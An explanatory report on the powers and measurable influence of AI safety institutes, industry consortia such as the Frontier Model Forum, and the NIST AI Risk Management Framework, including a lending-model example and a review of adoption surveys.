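# How influential are AI industry consortia, government AI safety institutes and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

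## What are these bodies, and what powers does each have?

Artificial intelligence (AI) industry consortia, government AI safety institutes and standards bodies all try to shape how companies build and use AI. Companies form or fund consortia to agree on practices, share information or build common tests. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Standards bodies write technical guidance for others to adopt. One of them is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In January 2023, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems.

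Almost none of these bodies can order a company to do anything, so any influence they have on what firms or governments do must come by other means. A firm may find a body's guidance useful, a customer may insist on it, or a legislature may write it into law. A developer may let a government tester in to avoid being seen to refuse. Which of these can happen depends on who set the body up, who pays for it, who takes part, what it produces and whether it has any power to compel.

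### NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered NIST to write the AI RMF. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code gave NIST's director two years from January 1, 2021 to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The word "voluntary" is in the statute, so NIST could not have made the framework binding. Congress also barred NIST from using the framework to require particular technology products, and told it to define terms such as fairness and explainability so that they apply across all sectors. The federal budget funds the work.

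NIST drafted the framework through an open process that took about 18 months. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a request for information in July 2021, a workshop that October, a concept paper in December, and two full drafts in 2022, each with a round of written comments and a workshop. NIST published the final text on January 26, 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page reports that more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed, but that figure doesn't show whose comments changed the text.

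NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first describes what makes an AI system trustworthy: it should be valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept under control. The second part, the Core, sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern** covers the organisation as a whole: its policies, its lines of responsibility, its training and its culture.
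- **Map** covers the setting of a particular system: what it is for, whom it could affect, and how.
- **Measure** covers testing and monitoring.
- **Manage** covers the decisions that follow, including whether to use the system at all.

The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve, such as having evaluated the system's fairness and bias and documented the results. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and allows organisations to pick the categories that suit them. A firm can therefore truthfully claim to use the AI RMF whether it has achieved six of these outcomes or all 72.

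Two companion documents, both voluntary like the framework itself, add detail. The Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the other, a July 2024 profile that applies the framework to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. NIST had planned to formally review the AI RMF by 2028, but it is already revising it.

### A loan-scoring model under the four functions

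A bank might use machine learning to decide who gets a personal loan. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies technology in finance, describes such models in its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026). The usual inputs are an applicant's payment history, the share of available credit already in use, the length and mix of the credit record, and recent applications for new credit. The model uses these to rank applicants by how likely they are to default. A lender might approve everyone who scores above 700, reject everyone below 600 and look more closely at the people in between. It can also use the score to set the price of a loan.

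The bank would normally begin with Govern. Its lawyers list the rules that apply. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook page for this function, gives nondiscrimination as an example. For lending in the United States, the main such rule is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and other protected characteristics in any part of a credit transaction (*The Fair Lending Model*, 2026). The bank makes its senior executives responsible for decisions about the model's risks and adds the model to an inventory of its AI systems. It also needs a policy for anything it buys from outside, such as credit-bureau data or a vendor's score.

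Under Map, the bank writes down what the model is for, how much risk the bank will accept and where the model lacks information. Missing information is a real problem in lending. FinRegLab cites an estimate that about 12.5% of US adults had too thin a credit record in 2020 for the most widely used scoring models to score them. Low-income people, younger adults and households of colour were over-represented among people with little or no record. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST researcher who has studied bias in credit decisions, points out in *Powerful AI Is Already Here* that a model trained on historical data can also repeat the prejudices of the time, so that some people pay an unfairly high interest rate or get no loan. By the end of this stage, the bank should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

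Under Measure, the bank tests the model. It checks whether the model predicts default for applicants who were not in the training data, and whether staff can explain a given refusal, which US lenders need to do anyway because rejected applicants are entitled to a statement of reasons. It also compares results across groups. People who did not build the model should do some of this checking. Suppose they find that the model approves 62% of applicants from one group and 48% from another, although the two groups have repaid past loans equally well.

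The Manage function covers how to respond to that gap. NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The bank could retrain the model with cash-flow records from applicants' accounts, which may help people with thin credit files. It could send borderline cases to a human underwriter. It could drop the model, and NIST reminds users in *Manage* that an AI system may be the wrong tool. Or it could accept the gap, record its reasons, and set up monitoring, an appeals channel and a way to switch the model off.

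That last option is available because NIST sets no maximum permissible gap. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so where no law or sector rule sets one, the organisation chooses its own. A bank that measured the 14-point difference, documented it and accepted it could have completed all four functions properly. Whether the difference is unlawful depends on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which a regulator or court would have to enforce because NIST has no power to do so. FinRegLab largely left fair-lending requirements out of its April 2026 guide because federal regulators were amending them.

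More specific guidance for lenders exists or is on the way. NIST (2022) announced a project on bias in AI systems that was to start with credit underwriting and produce a free practice guide. The Treasury's press release, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, presents a version of the AI RMF adapted to financial services. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that this version contains 230 control objectives. These give banks much more to work with than the AI RMF's 72 general outcomes, but the Treasury offers them as a resource for banks to adopt, and the release announces no new legal duty.

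### Government AI safety institutes

The institutes are younger and deal with a narrower range of systems, mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced an institute in November 2023, the month the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British institute began as a government taskforce in April 2023, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was meant to run as a "startup within government". The United States put its institute inside NIST and appointed its first leaders in February 2024.

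*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups these two with Japan's institute. All three are technical bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none can regulate. Their central work is evaluating models, for example by testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. They also do research, help write standards, and work with one another in an international network.

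The lack of regulatory power matters most for pre-release tests, meaning outside evaluations of a model before the public can use it. An institute needs access that only the developer can give, and it cannot require the developer to give it. If a test finds something alarming, the institute can tell the developer and its own government, but it cannot hold back the release.

Both founding institutes have since changed their names, the American one twice. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, which kept the initials UK AISI. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of regulation in the guise of national security and promised, "Innovators will no longer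 be limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. The second change followed President Trump's executive order to rename AI "super intelligence", and by October 2026 the body was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) uses the CAISSI name in reporting plans to transfer three of the center's senior officials.

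The second renaming barely changed the center's tasks. Those listed on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those in Lutnick's statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, giving priority to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems. In 2026 it examined GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released for anyone to download. CAISSI is also tasked with representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

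The US government asked AI developers for more in 2026 but still did not compel them. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with AI developers, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The order calls for a month of access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

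The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and was originally created to carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute later, when governments were setting up their network of institutes. It was the only body with regulatory powers among those the Centre for Future Generations compared. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission, acting through the Office, demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

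It is uncertain whether a regulator can also do an institute's work well. The Centre for Future Generations thought that the double role might make it harder for the Office to win companies' trust. The worry is reasonable, because UK AISI, unlike the Office, cannot fine a developer that shows it an unfinished model. The think tank also noted that more than 100 days after its launch the Office had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, while the British and American institutes had made comparable technical appointments within about 80 days. It suggested that the Office should concentrate on enforcement and leave the science to a new institution. The hiring comparison is weak evidence about how the Office performs now, because it dates from 2024, when all of these bodies were new. The difference in legal power is built into the AI Act and does not depend on hiring.

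### Industry consortia

Companies have set up several AI consortia, and the four best known differ a good deal in whom they admit and what they produce.

The Frontier Model Forum is the consortium closest to the institutes' subject, and it is for developers only. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining, and its *Membership* page listed those six companies in June 2025. Each of the six had one board seat in the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025), and people from policy and public affairs held most of the seats. The current membership is less certain, because the text of the Forum's home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, named only the four founders in November 2026.

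To join the Forum, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has a record of attention to safety, and that it intends to contribute. The first condition excludes nearly every company, and all universities and campaign groups. The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit. It publishes technical reports on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and its AI Safety Fund gives grants to outside researchers. The Forum's list of announcements also includes a March 2025 information-sharing agreement between members, which by February 2026 covered threats to frontier models and vulnerabilities in them. The Forum can reject applicants, but it has no legal authority over how members train or release models.

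The Partnership on AI is older and much broader. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in 2016, and its partners include companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations. Companies and charitable foundations fund it. It mostly produces guidance that its partners develop together, for example on synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered) and on the safe release of large models. Because the partners include critics of the industry, its recommendations can draw on support that a group made up only of developers could not provide, but the wording has to be acceptable to all of them.

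MLCommons develops AI benchmarks, which are standard tests that allow a fair comparison. It began in 2020 by running MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software. In 2024 it added a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which scores how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Its members include chip makers, cloud companies and academic researchers, and the member companies pay for much of the work. No company has to take the test, but MLCommons can publish scores, and a poor score may embarrass a company or lose it a sale.

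The Coalition for Secure AI is the newest of the four. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal and others launched it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, an established organisation for open technical standards. It works on security practices, such as checking where a model and its components came from and preparing defenders for attacks on AI systems. Its sponsors fund it, and anyone can use the guidance and tools it publishes.

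### Where the categories overlap

The three kinds of body overlap. NIST is home to both the AI RMF and CAISI, so one agency publishes guidance for every sector of the economy and also tests the most advanced models. The US institute also once ran its own consortium, which it launched in February 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and which grew to more than 280 organisations. The member list from NIST (2024) includes Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Mastercard, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the New York Public Library. It also includes two industry consortia, MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, the second of which was a founding member.

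The same few companies belong to several of the industry consortia. Google and Microsoft, for example, helped found the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI and the Coalition for Secure AI. When such a company adopts a new safety practice, several bodies can claim credit, and its membership in any one of them is weak evidence that that body deserves it.

| Body | Who set it up | Who pays | Who takes part | What it produces | Can it compel anyone? |
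|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (for the AI RMF) | US Congress ordered the framework; NIST wrote it | US federal budget | More than 240 organisations contributed to the first version; any organisation may use it | The AI RMF, its Playbook and profiles | No; the statute makes the framework voluntary |
| UK AISI | UK government, 2023 | UK government | Government technical staff; developers that grant access | Model evaluations and safety research | No |
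| CAISSI | US government, 2023, inside NIST | US federal budget | NIST staff; developers that sign voluntary agreements | Evaluations of US and foreign models; guidelines | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission, 2024 | EU budget | Commission staff; providers of models that fall under the AI Act | Codes of practice, model evaluations, enforcement | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Industry | Frontier developers only | Technical reports, information-sharing, research grants | No |
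| Partnership on AI | Six technology companies, 2016 | Companies and foundations | Companies, universities, civil society and media groups | Jointly written guidance | No |
| MLCommons | Technology companies and academics, 2020 | Largely member companies | Chip makers, cloud companies, researchers | Shared benchmarks | No |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Technology companies, under OASIS Open, 2024 | Sponsor companies | Technology and security firms | Security guidance and open tools | No |

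## What would show that a body has influence?

A body has influence if a firm or government does something that it would not have done without that body. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the body, so most judgements of influence rest on things that people can count, such as budgets, members and mentions in laws. These counts are useful, but a consortium can have hundreds of members and change nothing that any of them does. It helps to sort the evidence into five steps: (1) a body has resources; (2) it uses them to reach firms and governments; (3) some of these take up its guidance, tests or tools; (4) some of those change their practice; and (5) harm falls, if the new practice works.

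| Step | What people can measure | What the measures miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Budget, staff, computing power, legal mandate | Whether the body produces anything that others use |
| Reach | Members, downloads, citations, developers that grant access | Whether anyone acts differently after joining or reading |
| Uptake | Firms that say they use a framework; contracts and laws that name it; completed tests | How thoroughly firms carry the guidance out |
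| Changed practice | Differences in testing, safeguards or release decisions before and after | Whether the change would have come anyway |
| Reduced harm | Incidents, financial losses, complaints, gaps in error rates between groups | Unreported incidents, and other reasons for a rise or fall |

A body starts to have influence when it changes what firms do, even if the change makes no one safer. If the bank in the lending example accepts its 14-point gap, it has taken up the AI RMF and may well have changed its practice, but its applicants are no better off.

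Firms can also skip steps. If a hospital copies requirements from the AI RMF into a contract, its software supplier may start testing differently without having heard of NIST. The supplier would then answer "no" to a survey question about whether it used the framework.

Evidence gets scarcer towards the top of the ladder. Lane's report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), sets out a similar sequence of inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and goals, but finds no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. Lane also quotes a NIST plan, according to which none of the projects of the main international committee for AI standards dealt with measuring the effects of deployed AI systems on society. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left evaluation of the framework to "future NIST activities".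 NIST's roadmap for the framework proposed working with specialists in programme evaluation to gather users' experience.

Even uptake can go unmeasured for years. In 2014 NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework for organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and water systems. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that most of the nine lead agencies had no method for determining who was using the framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of 16 sectors and had identified improvements in two. One obstacle was that the agencies had no authority to obtain the information, according to Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022).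 The Department of Energy had started to track requests for cybersecurity toolkits, but that measures reach, since an organisation can request a toolkit and never open it. The AI RMF is for every sector of the economy, so its users are probably harder to count.

### The counterfactual and the selection problem

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the body had not existed or had not acted. Suppose a software company already tests its models for bias, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and has put a senior executive in charge of both. When NIST publishes the AI RMF, the company spends a week mapping its existing procedures to the framework and then announces that it has adopted it. Uptake has risen by one firm, but the company's practice has not changed. A company without such procedures would have to hire people and delay products, so it has more reason not to adopt the framework.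 The selection problem is that firms that already do what a framework recommends are more likely to adopt it than firms that would have to change.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, applies this objection to the Frontier Model Forum, the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, and the AI RMF. It concludes that "formalising existing practice among the willing" gives regulators "a floor that binds only the signatories" rather than a primary means of control.

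That conclusion is a little too quick, because a minimum standard matters if firms would otherwise drop below it. A developer in a hurry to release a model may keep a safety test that it would have dropped if it had not publicly promised to run it. To judge the promise's influence, one has to ask what the developer would have done in later years without it, as well as what it was doing when it signed. Voluntary cooperation can also go beyond existing practice. *Beyond Training* itself credits collaboration between laboratories, more than regulation, with the research consensus on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

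NIST's influence looks larger if the AI RMF is compared with no guidance than with guidance from someone else. Without the AI RMF, some firms would have had no framework. Others would have turned to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or to whatever their customers demanded. A legislature deciding whether to fund NIST's work should mostly compare the framework with the guidance that others would have supplied, though people who praise or criticise it usually compare it with no guidance.

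### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 firms, 60% say that they use a framework, which makes 600. Of those 600, 30% carry out most of it, which makes 180. Of those 180, 40% would have done the same things anyway, which makes 72. Subtracting them leaves 108 firms that do most of what the framework asks because of the framework:

1,000 × 0.60 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.40) = 108, or 10.8% of all firms.

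The framework's publisher could truthfully say that 60% of firms use it, but that is more than five times the share of firms whose practice it changed.

A good survey could establish the 60%, and audits could establish the 30%. Neither can measure the 40%, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 10% of the thorough users would have acted anyway, the framework changed 162 firms. If 80% would have, it changed 36. Those firms would look the same to an outsider in both cases.

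The figure of 108 also covers only full or nearly full uptake, not the framework's total effect. The other 420 firms that say they use the framework do not carry out most of it, but some may have made one important change, such as giving someone the authority to switch a system off. Some of the 400 firms that do not use it may have changed because a customer did. Anyone who wants a broader figure has to decide how much a partial change should count.

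### How the usual methods can mislead

Members and citations are easy to count, and anyone can repeat the count, but it gives every item the same weight. In the US institute's consortium of more than 280 organisations, Microsoft and the New York Public Library each counted once. Similarly, a statute that obliges firms to follow a framework and a statute that mentions it in passing each count as one citation, so a useful count of legal citations has to grade them by their legal force.

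Surveys measure practice more directly, but their results depend on who is asked. GAO's 2020 review covered 12 organisations, all of which used the cybersecurity framework and reported benefits. The review could not show what the framework did for organisations that tried it and gave up, or whether non-users had improved just as much. The wording of survey questions also matters, because a firm can truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF however few of the framework's outcomes it has achieved.

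A survey can also mislead when it is used to explain its own results. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how product managers handle the ethics of generative AI, asked respondents which responsible practices they had adopted and what conditions they worked under. It then estimated how the odds of adopting each practice varied with those conditions, allowing for firm size and industry. Each manager reported both the conditions and the practices, so an enthusiastic manager may have described both too favorably. The two would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. The study also recorded each practice only as adopted or not adopted. It acknowledges that this hides a good deal, so it puts its interview results first.

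Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by coding documents, which means sorting the contents of company policies or laws into fixed categories. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compared the conduct of 15 companies with the promises they made in 2023. This method can show whether a company kept its promises, but it is less reliable when a company acts without publishing anything, or publishes a policy and ignores it. A company that kept a promise may also have done the same thing without making it.

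Coding documents also gets less reliable as the collection grows. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a pilot in which researchers from CSET and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to sort more than 950 governance documents by the risks, industries and other topics they cover. They began by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. This check can catch gross errors, but six documents are a small sample of the legal styles in a collection that size.

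Comparing adopters with non-adopters, as researchers have done for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, at least includes the firms that stayed out, but it is subject to the selection problem. Suppose that 20 of the 400 non-users in the invented example, or 5%, do most of what the framework recommends, compared with 30% of the 600 users. If the whole gap of 25 percentage points were due to the framework, it would have changed 150 users, but the true number is 108, or 18 points. The other seven points are there because 12% of the users would have had these practices without the framework, compared with 5% of the non-users.

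observed gap (30 − 5 = 25) = effect of the framework (30 − 12 = 18) + head start (12 − 5 = 7)

Researchers can partly correct for the head start by measuring both groups before the framework appears and comparing how much each group changes. This works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the framework, which is a strong assumption because a new model or a scandal can push the careful firms to act first. Assigning firms to the framework at random would remove the problem, but Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive and suggests that evaluations using existing data can cost much less. As a rough guide, Lane cites a proposal to spend $5 million a year evaluating a national facility for AI research, or about 1% of the facility's planned budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

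Another approach is to follow one decision closely. If a developer postpones a release after a government institute has tested its model, an investigator would want to know when the institute reported its findings, what the developer's own staff had already found, who argued for the delay, and whether the developer had postponed other models that no institute tested. If the staff had discovered the same flaw a week earlier, the institute may only have confirmed a decision that was coming anyway. Done well, this approach gives the most direct evidence of cause. But the people who hold the documents have an interest in the conclusion, because the developer would like to seem responsive and the institute would like to seem necessary. Investigators also tend to pick dramatic cases over tests that changed nothing.

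Expert ratings are the quickest method and can cover things that can't be counted, such as whether developers respect an institute's staff. But experts know famous bodies better than obscure ones, and many have worked for the bodies they rate. If they have all read the same few reports, their agreement adds little evidence. Ratings are more useful when experts have to give reasons and rate a body's reach separately from its effect on what developers do.

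### When several bodies push the same firm

All of these methods work best when one body acts alone, which is rare. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, classified voluntary schemes for labour, human rights and environmental standards by who runs them. Their "Governance Triangle" has states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at its corners, and seven zones, one for each group alone, one for each pair and one for all three together. The Frontier Model Forum would belong in the firms' zone, the Partnership on AI in the zone that firms and NGOs share, and the AI RMF in the states' zone, which includes voluntary government programmes. Abbott and Snidal caution that any placement is approximate, since a group's role can change over a scheme's life. A scheme's place on the triangle also does not show how many firms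 follow it.

Abbott and Snidal point out that voluntary standards can become mandatory in practice when customers, campaigners or industry associations insist on them. They call it orchestration when states encourage this by convening, supporting and steering private bodies. Suppose NIST brings companies together, a consortium turns their discussion into a test, and a large customer then requires its suppliers to pass it. All three were necessary, so an evaluator who credits each with the whole change counts it three times. There is no obviously correct way to divide the credit.

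Abbott and Snidal also distinguish standards that solve coordination problems from those that address a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination problem, each participant gains more as others join. A shared benchmark is a fair example, because a score means more when competitors have taken the same test. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better if its rivals are cautious and it is not, and adding members does little to change that incentive. Reach is therefore decent evidence of influence for a body like MLCommons, whose purpose is to get companies to use the same tests, but poor evidence for an agreement to delay risky releases.

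They add that some firms have adopted largely symbolic codes in the hope of preventing binding regulation. An AI scheme that succeeded in this would have had a great deal of influence, but that influence would not appear in a count of citations in law.

### Two attempts at systematic comparison

*Decoding AI Governance*, which the Partnership on AI published jointly with Microsoft, introduces the "Anchors and Hooks" scheme for tracing how governance documents relate to one another. The scheme is often linked to the Brookings Institution, a US think tank that has published a discussion of it. Users first sort documents into layers, from broad international declarations at the top to detailed technical standards at the bottom, then plot them against topics such as transparency and safety. An anchor is a document that provides the foundation for others, and a hook is a document that builds from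 an anchor into another layer or topic.

The scheme's main example is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a mechanism backed by the G7 group of large economies through which organisations disclose how they reduce AI risks (Kerry, Kornbluh and colleagues, 2026). In *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) describe the framework as an anchor for documents on identifying and managing risk, and as a hook when it is connected to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. They also report that the number of layers grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025.

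The scheme is useful for judging influence at the lower steps of the ladder. It can show that a framework has become a common point of reference, which is evidence of reach and perhaps of light uptake by governments, but not that a firm changed anything or that the later document would have been different without the earlier one. The Partnership on AI calls its map "far from exhaustive", labels the scheme a draft, and accepts that different people may choose different anchors. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise worried about "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as foundations that the label stops being useful. They also noted that a document may not work in practice as its writers intended.

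The scheme is also harder to use for assessing NIST, because the published map takes its topics partly from the AI RMF's list of what makes AI trustworthy. Other documents will therefore tend to look close to the AI RMF on the map. The Partnership and Microsoft designed the scheme to make governance more coherent and did not offer it as a measure of influence.

Participants also suggested maps showing firms that compliance with one framework largely satisfies several others, including the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. These maps would save firms work but make influence harder to attribute, because one set of procedures would count as uptake of every framework on the map.

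The other attempt, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), rates how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of the most capable AI systems. Researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, with a cut-off of August 31, 2026. The answers place each country in a tier from S (highest) through A, B and C to D (lowest) on each of 22 indicators. Fixed rules determine the tier, so a country can't make up for a missing requirement by collecting points elsewhere. About two-thirds of the countries reached S or A for setting and updating standards, but only about a quarter did so for reporting incidents.

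The indicator for coordination and regulation shows the limits of this method. A country that has an AI safety institute, but no coordinating body and no regulator with powers over AI, gets a C whether its institute has persuaded every major developer to fix dangerous flaws or has never tested a model. A country can reach A without an institute. A few questions come closer to measuring influence, such as whether foreign institutions have used a country's safety benchmarks or datasets to evaluate models.

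The World Internet Conference is careful about some of these limits. It treats records of enforcement separately from the existence of a rule, because "adoption of a rule is not equivalent to implementation". It also warns that failing to find evidence does not prove that nothing exists, which matters most for governments that publish little. The answers need checking because China was one of the countries assessed, the writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The published rules make that checking easier. But even if every answer were correct, the answers would describe what countries have, mostly resources and formal arrangements. The result for the United States does not separately show NIST or the testing institute inside it, and EU law counts towards the results for France, Germany and Italy.

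### Can one scale rank them all?

A government that can fund either a testing institute or more standards work has to compare the two somehow, and if nobody offers a ranking, habit and lobbying will determine how it ranks them. A common scale would also stop each body from choosing the measure that makes it look best. Consortia like to report their members, institutes report the models they have tested, and standards bodies report how many organisations took part.

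Which body ranks as more influential depends on the unit of measurement. If UK AISI persuades one developer to repair a safeguard in a model with several hundred million users, it has changed one firm, while the invented framework above changed 108. Counting firms puts the framework far ahead, counting affected users probably puts the institute ahead, and weighting by the severity of the harm could reverse the order again. Evidence cannot settle which weights are right, because that depends on how much one cares about rare catastrophes compared with common injustices such as unfair loan refusals. The World Internet Conference declined to combine its tiers into overall scores even for countries, which have more in common with one another than NIST has with the Frontier Model Forum.

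A single ranking of these bodies would therefore mostly reflect its author's choice of weights. Narrower rankings are more defensible because evidence can help settle them, such as which body has most often changed a developer's decision about a release, or which has most affected the wording of laws. Although the bodies differ in their aims, each exists to get somebody to act differently, so each should be able to name a firm or government that did, and give some reason to think it would not have done so anyway.

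## How many firms use the NIST framework, and how thoroughly?

Depending on the survey, about 30% to 50% of respondents say their organisation uses the AI RMF or takes some account of it. Far fewer organisations seem to do most of what it recommends, although the surveys don't show how many of the 72 subcategories each organisation achieves.

Survey results are hard to compare because the surveys don't clearly distinguish between four levels of familiarity or use. A firm may only have heard of the AI RMF. It may use the framework to guide decisions, such as what to put in a policy on buying AI tools. It may map its controls to the framework by listing its existing procedures beside the subcategories they match. Or it may carry out the subcategories, including those that require new staff, new tests or a delay to a product.

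### Surveys that name the AI RMF

The most recent figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI. In its survey, conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, 33% of respondents said the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) influenced their organisations' decisions about responsible AI. More respondents named the EU's data protection law (60%), the EU's AI Act (43%) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (36%), while 12% said no law or standard influenced them. The gap between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 is too small to mean much in a survey of this size.

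McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations responded to the survey in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in them. Firms where nobody does that work had little chance of taking part, so the 33% figure is probably too high for firms in general. It may be too low for American firms, because the AI RMF is an American document and the survey covered most of the world apart from China.

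AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025) gives a higher figure, with 49% of organisations "aligning with" the AI RMF in a survey of more than 400 governance, risk and compliance professionals. The respondents worked in the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program*. "Aligning" could describe a firm that has finished implementing the framework or one that has only just started.

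An older survey, run by IAPP, the main professional association for privacy specialists, and the accounting firm EY, put use at 42% within a year of the framework's publication (IAPP, 2023). IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024) describes the 42% as organisations that use the AI RMF "to manage AI risk". Each survey used a different question and a different group of respondents, so the figures of 42%, 49% and 33% do not show that use rose and then fell.

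Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) comes closest to measuring awareness. In it, 30% of respondents said their development teams had been taught about the AI RMF. Among technical leaders the figure was 40%, and small companies reported only 14% familiarity with most major standards. Fewer organisations teach developers about the framework than claim to align with it. Differences between the survey samples may explain the whole gap, but compliance departments may also often do the aligning without involving the people who build the systems.

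| Survey and sponsor | Sample | What respondents reported | Result | Closest of the four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, with EY, 2023 | Respondents to a survey on privacy governance | Using the AI RMF to manage AI risk | 42% | Being guided by it, to an unknown depth |
| Gradient Flow, paid for by Pacific AI, February to May 2025 | 351 people recruited through newsletters, partners and adverts; 316 in the main analysis | Educating development teams about it | 30% | Having heard of it |
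| AuditBoard, with Panterra, 2025 | More than 400 governance, risk and compliance professionals | "Aligning with" it | 49% | Being guided by it or mapping controls to it |
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations, none in China | It influences decisions on responsible AI | 33% | Being guided by it |

### How much of it do firms carry out?

None of these results measures the fourth answer, but AuditBoard's survey allows a rough upper limit. Only 25% of its respondents kept documentation of their AI models, which the AI RMF asks for under Measure. Suppose that every one of those organisations was also among the 49% aligning with the framework. That would still leave 24 points' worth of aligning organisations without model documentation:

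(49 − 25) / 49 = 49%

If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least about half of the organisations that claimed to align with the AI RMF had not achieved one of its basic outcomes. The true share is probably higher, because some organisations that document their models will not be following the AI RMF. The same calculation gives at least 53% for access controls, which 23% enforced.

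These answers may be imprecise. AuditBoard reports that 45% of organisations monitored how people used AI but only 28% logged that use, and it is hard to monitor use without recording it. AuditBoard sells software for managing risk and compliance, so it benefits if customers believe that the framework matters and that they are behind on it. Pacific AI, which sponsored Gradient Flow's survey, sells AI governance tools and has a similar interest.

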